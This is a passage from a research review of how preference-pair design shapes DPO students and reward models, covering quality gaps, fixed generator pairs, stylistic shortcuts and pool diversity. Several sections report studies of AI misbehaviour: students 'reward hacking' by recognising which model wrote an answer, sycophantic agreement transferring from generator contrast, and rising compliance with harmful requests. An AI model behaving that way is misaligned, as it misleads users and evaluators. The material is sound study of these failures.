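As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues reject the lowest-scoring of five random answers and choose the highest-scoring of all n. As n rose from 5 to 200, all four student models improved, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100. Better chosen answers helped once the rejected ones stopped getting worse, which fits Pan's account.

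### Moderate gaps between good answers

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT in *AIR*. They collected answers from that model and other open models, and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score them from 0 to 9. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the highest average over six benchmarks, 1.29 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.42 above pairs with a gap of 4 or more. Because the top score is 9, the rejected answer in a pair with a gap of 4 or more can score at most 5.

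The team then varied the chosen answer's score while keeping the same mix of gaps. Pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. This large effect reflects the quality of both answers, because keeping the same mix of gaps means the rejected answers' scores rise too. For example, a pair scored 9 and 7 replaces one scored 3 and 1. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to both answers being competent but still distinguishable.

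In a final test with 14,000 pairs, they added their rules one at a time. Selecting pairs with moderate gaps raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60, and then requiring high scores raised it to 43.96. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the rules were added.

High-scoring chosen answers didn't help in every design. In an experiment by He et al., the student averaged 16.9 on three benchmarks before training. Its average fell to 15.9 when other models wrote all the chosen answers and the student wrote all the rejected ones, but rose to 29.4 when both sources supplied both kinds of answer. Pan's result that training with student-written rejected answers approximates SFT on the chosen answers doesn't apply here, because it requires the student to keep writing new rejected answers. He et al. used a fixed set, so the downward push on those answers no longer canceled out once the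 student's writing had changed.

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) selected UltraFeedback prompts by the quality and spread of their answers. They scored each prompt's four answers by similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, then calculated the mean and variance of those scores. They put the third of the prompts with the highest variance in one group and split the rest into a high-mean and a low-mean group. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B.

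| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low mean | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high mean | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Full dataset | 18.2% | 17.5% |

With SimPO, training on the high-mean group, a third of the data, beat training on the full dataset. With DPO, it came close to the full dataset but didn't beat it, and for Mistral-7B it did no better than a random third. Under SimPO, both a high mean and low variance were necessary. Selecting for a high mean alone gave Llama 4.8%, and selecting for low variance alone gave 6.3%.

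The poor result for high-variance prompts conflicts with Pang and colleagues' finding that the widest gaps in UltraFeedback worked best for Llama-3-8B. Wrong labels could explain part of the conflict. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained on the original GPT-4 labels, which often disagreed with their own scores in the high-variance and low-mean groups. For example, one prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 scored the correct reply, "LaVern Baker", at 2.75 and two wrong replies at 3.25 and 3.0. Pang's team sorted pairs by the gap between the judge's own scores, so their widest-gap group probably had more reliable labels.

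### When weak chosen answers are enough

Geng and colleagues improved students using chosen answers worse than the students' own, so the quality of the chosen answers can't be a strict limit on how good a student becomes. They concluded that chosen answers need only be about as good as the student's, and that beyond that point the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers decides the result. Pan and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite with the same student, so a difference in student strength can't explain the disagreement.

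The choice of tests explains some of the difference between Pan's and Geng's results. In Pan's experiments, chosen quality mattered most on AlpacaEval 2, where the student gained 10.7 points. Geng's main result is an average over 11 benchmarks, so a gain of that size on one test would raise it by only about one point. Pan's figures also show little effect of chosen quality on GSM8K and IFEval, where Geng's student surpassed the models that wrote its chosen answers. A student may be able to copy the fuller, better-organized answers that a chat judge rewards. In math, it may already have the necessary skill and only need to learn to use it more reliably.

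The size of the gap probably explains more. Geng's gains leveled off at an average gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale. If most of Pan's pairs were already past that point, making the rejected answers worse would add little, and making the chosen answers better would be the main way left to improve the student. The two studies use different reward scales, so they can't confirm this directly. But in Xiao's results, which come from a single student, the rejected answer mattered a great deal when it was nearly as good as the chosen one and very little across a broad range below that. High-quality answers also can't make up for the lack of a gap. Geng's student got worse when Qwen's 72B model wrote the chosen answers and its 32B model wrote the rejected ones.

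How weak the chosen answers can be still depends on how strong the student is. In Geng's experiments, chosen answers from a model far weaker than the student helped less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers predicted. But Pan's low-over-worst pairs raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, more than half the gain from the best pairs. Those chosen answers were evidently good enough to help, though Pan and colleagues don't report how the student's own answers would have ranked among the five.

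A student weaker than the models that generated the pool can learn both from the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers and by imitating the chosen ones, so better chosen answers should help it more. A student stronger than every generator has little to imitate and must learn mainly from the gap, so it may benefit less from adding a slightly better generator than from making sure the chosen answer is reliably better than the rejected one.

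## When style reveals which model wrote the answer

When the same two models write every pair of answers and the label always favors the supposedly stronger one, a student model can match every label by recognizing which model wrote each answer, even where the other model's answer is better. Any habit that distinguishes the two models, such as using headings, is then a spurious feature.

Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier could identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text. The classifier still did well when the prompts controlled the answers' length and format, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy. Word choice alone therefore provides much of the information needed to identify a model.

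The labels in a fixed pair directly reward recognizing which model wrote an answer. For such a pair, the ratio π⁺/π⁻ in Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal student compares how likely the two generators are to write a given answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, likewise note that the logarithm of this ratio is the reward that best explains such labels. A correct solution or a heading raises that reward if the larger model produces it more often.

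Correctness may distinguish only a minority of the pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked seven sets of size-labeled pairs against known answers and found that only 18–24% had one right answer and one wrong one. In those pairs, the larger model was right about 66% of the time on reasoning problems and 84–89% of the time on search tasks. In the other pairs, the label could reflect a better explanation or only the larger model's writing habits.

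### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single feature gives away. Take any yes-or-no property of an answer, such as containing a numbered list. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's answers that have it and p_r the share of the rejected model's. A simple rule guesses that the answer with the list is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both answers have a list or neither does. Its accuracy is

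p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

If the rejected model writes more lists, the rule is reversed, so in general the accuracy is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. The table shows the calculation for a chosen model that writes lists 80% of the time and a rejected model that writes them 30% of the time.

| Answers with a list | Share of pairs | Correct guesses, as a share of all pairs |
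|---|---|---|
| Chosen only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 56% |
| Rejected only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

Curci and colleagues assume that the two models' answers are independent, but a prompt that asks for a list makes both answers more likely to contain one. The result holds without this assumption, because the share of pairs with a list only in the chosen answer, minus the share with one only in the rejected answer, is always p_c − p_r.

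Several such features together predict the label better than any one of them. If three independent features are each 75% accurate, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time, and a vote among 11 is right 97% of the time. Real features are correlated, so each one adds less, but a language model can pick up far more than 11.

Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because p_c and p_r are properties of the two generators. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel over a large dataset, but a generator's habits push the student in the same direction in every batch. Ten times as much data would only make the estimate of the 75% more precise.

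An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the chosen model writes lists in 80% of chat answers and 30% of math answers, the rejected model writes them in 30% of chat answers and 80% of math answers, and the dataset is half chat and half math. Both models then write lists in 55% of their answers, so the average shows no difference between them. But the student is given the prompt, so it can use the difference within each subject, where lists predict the label 75% of the time.

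With a pool of generators, the same formula applies to the average of p_c − p_r over all pairs. If the model that wrote the chosen answer uses lists more often than the other model in half of the pairs, and less often by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero and the rule does no better than guessing. This requires the same styles to appear among both chosen and rejected answers, which is why UltraFeedback included several sizes of one model family. The feature must also be unrelated to what the judge rewards. If stronger models write longer answers, or if the judge favors lists, some of the bias remains however many generators the pool has.

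Data from mixed sources does contain such biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train several open reward models. When only one answer used a list format, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then wrote test pairs that differed mainly in one such feature. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The 54.4% rate in the training data seems too close to even to explain all of that disagreement, so some of the preference may come from the language models that the reward models were built on.

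### Fixed pairs against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues tested their account with the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The dataset's original answers came from many models, and a judge ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but generated new answers with five fixed pairs of models, always treating the larger model's answer as the better one. They then trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on each dataset and averaged its scores on IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. Its average before this training was 38.75.

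| Preference data | Change in average score | Pairs with a longer chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool with a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |

The fixed pairs lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. Length can't be the whole reason, since the two OLMo pairs had almost no length bias and still did badly. The team had also used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability change by its length, which reduces the reward for longer answers. The OLMo pairs may have done badly with this student for a separate reason. Their rejected answers came from the finished version of OLMo 2 1B, so training pushed the student away from writing much like its own. With four other students, the OLMo 2 32B over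 1B pair ranked first or second of the five.

Six more student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, were trained separately on the original data and on the response pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. The original data improved all six, by 0.52 to 3.83 points. The Qwen3 pairs improved three and made the other three worse, with changes from −2.99 to +1.64 points.

The students nevertheless fit the fixed pairs better. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive implicit reward margin, was about 27% higher than on the judged data, and the margins were larger. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking because the students did better on the training objective but not on the benchmarks. But part of the difference would probably appear without any stylistic shortcut, because a rule based on model size is perfectly consistent, while a judge's labels include mistakes and near-ties that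 no student can predict.

The answers themselves provide more direct evidence. The team took solutions to GSM8K problems from two model pairs and recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and boxed answers, but not length. They then used a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers by these features alone. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% on an OLMo pair with little length bias and 100% on a pair picked to show how extreme the problem can be. Guessing would give 50%. These figures cover only math problems. The team also didn't change the features and retrain the students, so the evidence linking formatting to lower scores remains indirect.

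These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best fixed pair matched the Tülu 3 dataset, and with Lee and colleagues' gains on science and programming. Curci's team used different students and generators from both groups, so several differences could explain the conflict. Geng's Tülu and OLMo students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and had been through only SFT. Curci's one SFT-only student whose base model matched the dataset was much smaller, and most of the other students were finished chat models. Curci and colleagues also sampled answers at a low temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's writing more uniform and its style easier to recognize.

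The learning rate also mattered. Fixed pairs often caused large losses at 10⁻⁶, and the best results frequently came at 10⁻⁷. Some early runs tried only the higher rates, which may have made fixed pairs look worse than they are. Needing a lower learning rate is still a practical drawback. Other teams have had failures too. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, pairs from 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of a search model lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a multi-step question test by 1.3 points.

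### More generators without a judge

If authorship is the problem, adding generators should help even without a judge. To test this, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a programming test. They paired answers from models in different tiers and treated the higher-tier answer as the chosen one. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks.

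| Student | Average fixed pair | Nine generators, no judge | Original pool with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three students, the nine generators recovered between a sixth and two-fifths of the performance lost to the judged data. Much of the gain was in following instructions. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat improved by 9.1 points on IFEval, while its average on the other six tests fell by 0.9.

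The experiment changed both which models wrote the answers and how many did, since the nine were roughly the ones behind the original dataset. A mixture of seven models from the earlier fixed pairs helped the first three students less. In that mixture, three models wrote only chosen answers and four wrote only rejected ones. In the nine-model set, the middle tier wrote both, so its style alone could no longer predict the label.

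A student that learned to recognize all nine models could still predict every label, because a higher-tier model always beat a lower-tier one, but nine styles are harder to learn than two. With a judge, recognizing the models predicts the labels less reliably, because the judge sometimes prefers the weaker model's answer. This may explain part of the remaining difference.

### Traits that no single answer shows

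The student can also pick up traits much less visible than formatting. Blank and colleagues tested models for sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 questions with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

About half of its DPO data came from a fixed pair, with Qwen3-32B's responses preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's. Most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Training on the fixed-pair half alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing those labels produced 0.6%, well below the student's starting rate. Training on the GPT-4.1-judged data alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

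Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the student moved toward the model that wrote the chosen answers. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this ratio also tracks differences in size and ability, and the correlation alone can't separate these causes.

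The training data hardly shows the behavior. Chosen answers endorsed the user's view in 5.9% of cases and rejected answers in 6.4%. Only 11 conversations included a factual correction from the user, and none contained sycophantic agreement. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behavior did not reduce it, while training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Filtering out individual pairs therefore does little to prevent the behavior.

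SFT on the chosen answers caused less than half the increase that DPO did, whereas six other methods that compare chosen with rejected answers caused at least as large an increase as DPO. The contrast between the two models that wrote the answers evidently matters more than the chosen text. This fits the drop in jailbreak resistance that Geng and colleagues saw after training on answers from a fixed pair of models, the larger of which was easier to jailbreak.

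### Safety training on the student's own answers

Another way to keep authorship from predicting the label is to have the student write both answers. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such self-generated pairs with six other designs, using the same 10,000 prompts for every design. The six students were Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all given the same SFT on general and safety data.

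On general tasks, the choice of design made almost no difference to average scores. With UltraFeedback prompts, each student's average over five tests of knowledge and common sense varied by at most two points. Some larger differences on individual tests canceled out. One Mistral model scored 10 points lower on MMLU and 11 points higher on TruthfulQA when trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones than when trained on the original pairs. The tests are also multiple choice, so they could miss differences in how well a model writes.

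The team then repeated the comparison with prompts from a safety dataset and measured how often each student complied with 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average rate | Range over six students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer in the original dataset | Student's | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's | Student's | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 54% | 30–66% |
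| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Human-preferred answer in the original dataset | The other original answer | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 14% | 1–29% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every student. All three designs with averages above 50% took the rejected answers from the student and the chosen ones from elsewhere, so the student could predict the label just by recognizing its own writing.

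Wang and colleagues found signs of this shortcut. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, but it declined slowly with self-generated pairs. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff, separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's with almost no overlap. Its scores for chosen and rejected self-generated answers overlapped much more.

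Across all students and designs, the safest results came when the classifier could tell the two answers apart moderately well. When it was almost always right, the students seemed to learn surface differences. When it did very poorly, the two answers may have differed too little in safety, or the labels may have been inconsistent.

The team also tried removing specific cues from the pairs that set human-preferred answers against the student's. Before these changes, one student complied with 51% of 100 harmful requests. The rate was 49% after matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers. With so few requests, a two-point change means little. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that a model's word choice still identifies it after the obvious cues are gone. If that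 is also true here, it would explain why all three fixes failed.

These results don't show that using several generators is harmful in general, although the paper's title suggests it is. The pool of 11 models did better than the pool of six for four of the six students. The designs also differed in how pairs were labeled. A reward model picked the winner in the pools and in the self-generated pairs, but in the GPT-4o pairs, no one checked that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the student's. Having the reward model relabel the GPT-4o pairs would help separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of recognizable authors.

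The advantage of self-generated pairs over the large pool also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the average rate was 36% for the pool of 11, 54% for self-generated pairs and 77% for pairs that ranked GPT-4o's answers above the student's. The designs that paired another source's answers with the student's did worst on both measures.

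### Choosing pairs that differ mainly in quality

A dataset's builders can also look for pairs with a large difference in quality and few other differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a score for this, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = [σ(r_Δ) − 0.5] / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

Here r_Δ is a reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance, e_Δ, is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. p_Δ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers. If r_Δ is 0.04, e_Δ is 400 and p_Δ is 99, DCRM is 0.01/500, or 0.00002. With the same reward difference but distances of 800 and 199, DCRM is half as large. Long answers usually have larger edit distances, so DCRM tends to be higher for short ones.

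Huang and Goyal built several datasets from UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval for two students, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. DCRM values are dataset averages for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, in the paper's scaled units.

| Source of the answers | DCRM | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Student wrote both | 4.54 | 22.4% | 22.8% |
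| Gemma-2-9B wrote both | 2.87 | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B wrote both | 1.59 | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model picked the winner | 1.13 | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma always chosen over Mistral | 0.43 | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Pairs written by a single model mostly did best, but they had another advantage. The researchers drew five answers from that model and kept the pair with the largest reward difference, whereas the two-model sets had only one answer from each model.

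The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner because the answers are identical. The reward model preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma reversed about 30% of the labels. This nearly halved the smaller student's win rate and left it below its starting point. Across both students and four chat measures, always choosing Gemma lowered six of the eight scores. The smaller student's Arena-Hard score was an exception, rising from 10.9% to 14.9%. Reversing the labels makes some of them wrong and also makes authorship a perfect predictor of which answer is preferred, and the experiment can't separate the harm done by each.

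The fixed pair, in which Gemma's answer was always chosen, did change what the students learned. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini list the three most prominent differences between two answers and counted those that were real improvements, such as greater helpfulness. In the training pairs, improvements made up 39.9% of the differences with the reward model's labels and 36.3% with the fixed pair. When they compared the larger student's answers before and after training, the figures were 28.7% and 18.8%. Students trained on the fixed pair also picked up habits from Gemma, such as using more emojis.

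Across a larger set of training runs, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. The researchers then used DCRM to select pairs from existing answers. For pairs written by Gemma and Mistral, this raised the smaller student's win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%, though the new set had more candidates to choose from. In a fairer test, they reselected pairs from the same self-generated answers. The smaller student's win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%, and the larger student's stayed at 22.4%. Selecting by similarity alone gave the larger student a win rate of only 14.8%, because it also removed the differences worth learning.

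Builders can also add pairs that contradict a shortcut, but only if they can identify the shortcut first. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate features such as length or jargon, labeled the rewritten versions as worse, and trained reward models on these pairs. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on a general reward-model benchmark held steady.

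*Learning from One Another* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes Delta Preference Transfer, in which one generator writes both answers to a math problem, so the pair doesn't mix two models' styles. The rejected answer contains a deliberate fault: a step that contradicts correct earlier reasoning, a conclusion reached too soon, or an invented outside source added to correct mathematics. The label comes from the planted fault, so the method needs no judge or reward model, and the generator doesn't have to be stronger than the student.

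Su and colleagues report that their method consistently improved mathematical reasoning, with Qwen3-4B as the student, and matched or beat competing methods. The planted faults could still create shortcuts of their own. For example, solutions that stop too soon will usually be shorter, so a student trained on many of them could learn to write longer solutions without reasoning any better.

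## How a varied pool compares with a narrow one

A judged pool costs far more than a fixed pair because many models have to answer each prompt and a judge has to evaluate their answers. To measure the benefit of the extra spending, researchers have to change the pool and the pairing rule while keeping the prompts and the student model the same. Melikidze and colleagues did this in ActiveUltraFeedback, using the UltraFeedback prompts and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the main student model in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

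### Thirty generators and one judge

The pool's 30 open-weight models come from 12 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Every model answered every prompt at a temperature of 1.0, with a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. The team dropped UltraFeedback's instruction to express uncertainty in a set form, so that the judge wouldn't mark answers down for expressing doubt.

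The judge, Qwen 3 235B, is one of the 30 generators, so it also scored its own answers. For each of UltraFeedback's four aspects, the team calculated an expected score from the judge's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5. In a trial on about 60,000 pairs, single-digit scores tied in 14.7% of pairs, while expected scores never tied. Letting the judge reason before scoring raised the tie rate to 11.3%, because it then usually put nearly all its probability on one digit.

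Finding the best and worst of 30 answers takes 30 judgments per prompt. Melikidze's team reduced this to two by estimating the rewards first. A frozen reward model with 4 billion parameters turns each answer into a list of numbers, and 20 small networks each predict a reward from that list. The average prediction is the estimate, r, and the standard deviation of the 20 predictions is its uncertainty, u. Each answer has a reward range from r − cu to r + cu, where c is 1 or 2. A penalty keeps each network close to its own random starting point, so their predictions tend to differ for answers unlike those in the data collected so far.

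The system works through the prompts in batches of 64. For each batch, it picks two answers per prompt, has the judge score them, and retrains the 20 networks on the pairs collected so far.

### How each rule picks a pair

Four of the nine pairing rules don't use the estimates. One picks two answers at random, and another pairs the best and worst of all 30. The third is UltraFeedback's rule, which takes four answers and pairs the best with another chosen at random. The fourth always labels Qwen3 32B's answer as preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's and needs no judge.

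The other five rules use the ranges. Suppose a prompt has four candidates with these reward ranges: A, 1.8 to 2.2; B, 1.5 to 2.1; C, −0.5 to 1.5; and D, −2.0 to −1.0.

| Rule | How it picks two answers | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Takes the two answers whose comparison is least certain | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws a value from each range and takes the highest, then redraws until a different answer is highest | A and B |
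| MaxMinLCB | Takes the answer with the best worst-case odds against its toughest rival, then takes that rival | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Draws a value from each range and takes the highest, then redraws and takes the lowest | D with A (81% of the time) or B |
| DeltaUCB | Takes the pair with the largest gap the ranges allow | A and D |

InfoMax picks B and C because B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 50% to 93%, the widest interval of any pair. DeltaUCB picks A and D because the top of A's range is 4.2 above the bottom of D's. If C's range reached down to −3, DeltaUCB would pick A and C instead, and the judge's verdict would help narrow the estimate for C.

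InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which a system repeatedly compares two options and learns only which one won. DTS and MaxMinLCB aim to find the best option without wasting comparisons on poor ones. Melikidze's team based DRTS and DeltaUCB on delta learning, the idea that a student learns from the difference between two answers.

### Two strong answers teach little

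The student averaged 50.6 on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. The table gives the judge's mean scores for each rule's pairs and the student's gain in points after DPO.

| Pairing rule | Answers judged per prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Average gain | Gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | +4.6 | +3.6 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
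| Best against worst | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +11.1 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | +13.7 | +7.7 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | +12.7 | +8.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | +12.0 | +6.7 |

MaxMinLCB finds two excellent answers, as intended, but the student learns almost nothing from comparing them. UltraFeedback's rule and DRTS choose answers with the same mean score, 4.75, but DRTS pairs them with much worse rejected answers, and its gain is more than three times as large. Pan and colleagues, with the same student, had found that the quality of the rejected answer mattered little. The ceiling on the judge's scale may explain some of the conflict, since chosen answers that all score close to 5 can still differ in quality.

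Newer generators didn't help by themselves. Training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, from the 2023 pool with GPT-4 as judge, raised the average by 3.7 points, while training on pairs chosen from the new pool by the same rule raised it by 3.6.

A wider gap doesn't always mean a larger gain either. Pairing the best response with the worst gives a mean gap of 3.3 points, but DRTS did slightly better with 2.8, and the fixed pair did better still with 1.6. Random pairs produced little gain with a mean gap of 0.96, although Geng and colleagues found that gains leveled off at about 0.55. They used GPT-4o as the judge, so the two scales may not match. The mean gap for random pairs can also combine many near-ties with a few very wide gaps.

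AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects these averages. The student started at only 8.3% on that test, and best against worst raised its score by 28.9 points, about two-thirds of the rule's total gain over the four tests. Nearly all the rest came from TruthfulQA, which rose by 15.0 points. On GSM8K and IFEval, where a program can check the answers, best against worst did worse than random pairing: GSM8K rose by 2.2 points and IFEval fell by 1.6. The fixed pair and DRTS gained about 5 points on each.

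The scores for DRTS and DeltaUCB are also somewhat inflated. When the team repeated both with five random seeds, the average gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points instead of 12.7 and 12.0. The team had also tuned the settings of the reward estimates for each of the five rules that use them, an advantage the simpler rules didn't have. At 11.4 points, DRTS only matches best against worst, so its remaining benefit is that it needs fewer judgments. That benefit is hypothetical in these experiments, because the team had the judge score all 30 answers in advance. Generating the answers took about 600 GPU hours, and scoring them took another 600.

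### Pools of only large or only small models

Melikidze and colleagues then kept DRTS as the pairing rule and changed the pool.

| Pool | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | +6.0 | +1.9 | +12.9 | +24.0 | +11.2 |
| 15 largest | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +5.9 | +1.7 |
| 15 smallest | +5.0 | +3.6 | +10.0 | +10.5 | +7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +7.0 | +2.5 | +11.4 | +15.2 | +9.0 |

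The pool of large models did worst by far. Its smallest member is Gemma 3 27B, so even the lowest-ranked of its 15 answers will usually be good, leaving DRTS no clearly bad answer to reject. Pairs of two good answers have less reliable labels and may also actively harm the model trained on them, as Geng and colleagues suspected when they paired Qwen's 72B and 32B models.

The 15 smallest models have from 0.5 billion to about 23 billion parameters, and their writing ranges from very weak to competent. Excluding AlpacaEval 2, the average gain was 6.2 points with these models, compared with 6.9 with all 30 and 7.0 with the ten at the extremes. The large models seem to have helped mainly with chat answers.

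Melikidze's team concludes that a pool's diversity matters more than its size, but the pools differ in average quality, range of quality, number of models and model families all at once. The team doesn't report judge scores for the reduced pools, so the quality gap in each is unknown. It tested only DRTS, a rule that depends on having a bad response to reject.

The fixed pair helps separate the effect of a wide quality range from the effect of model variety. It uses two models from one family, the narrowest pool possible, yet under DPO it produced a larger gain than any rule that used all 30 models. The two models are far apart in quality, which suggests that the student benefited from the quality range and not from the number of models. A direct test would compare pools with the same spread of scores but different numbers of families.

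### Reward models and other losses

The fixed pair's success doesn't extend to every use. Melikidze's team trained reward models on the same pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the starting model scored 29.0%. They also trained students with SimPO and IPO, two alternatives to DPO. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, and IPO trains toward a fixed margin on each pair instead of always rewarding a larger one. The table shows gains in points.

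| Pairing rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | +3.6 | +13.5 | +18.1 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst | +11.1 | +15.1 | +14.8 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 | +29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.6 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 | +31.2 |
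| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 | +33.9 |

The fixed-pair rule produced worse training data for reward models than every other rule. It also came last with three other sets of prompts. On the Tülu 3 prompts, the gain was 8.5 points with the fixed pair and 36.0 with random pairs.

Reward models and DPO students learn from the same kind of loss, so the difference probably comes from what they have to do after training. A reward model has to rank answers from many sources, and one that has only learned to tell Qwen3 32B from Qwen3 0.6B has little basis for ranking answers that neither wrote. A DPO student only has to write answers, and writing more like the larger model may be enough to raise its scores.

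The InfoMax results also suggest that reward models need broad coverage, including mediocre answers, more than they need excellent chosen answers. InfoMax produced the weakest chosen answers of any rule and only a tiny DPO gain, but its reward model did slightly better than one trained on random pairs. It often selected small, older models, whose answers vary unpredictably from good to bad.

Reward models need more data than DPO students. DPO students trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat students trained on 60,000 random pairs, whereas reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback data. In the runs with five seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB raised the reward model's score by 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as random pairing. If those runs used comparable settings, choosing pairs for a large gap has no clear benefit for reward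 models on these prompts.

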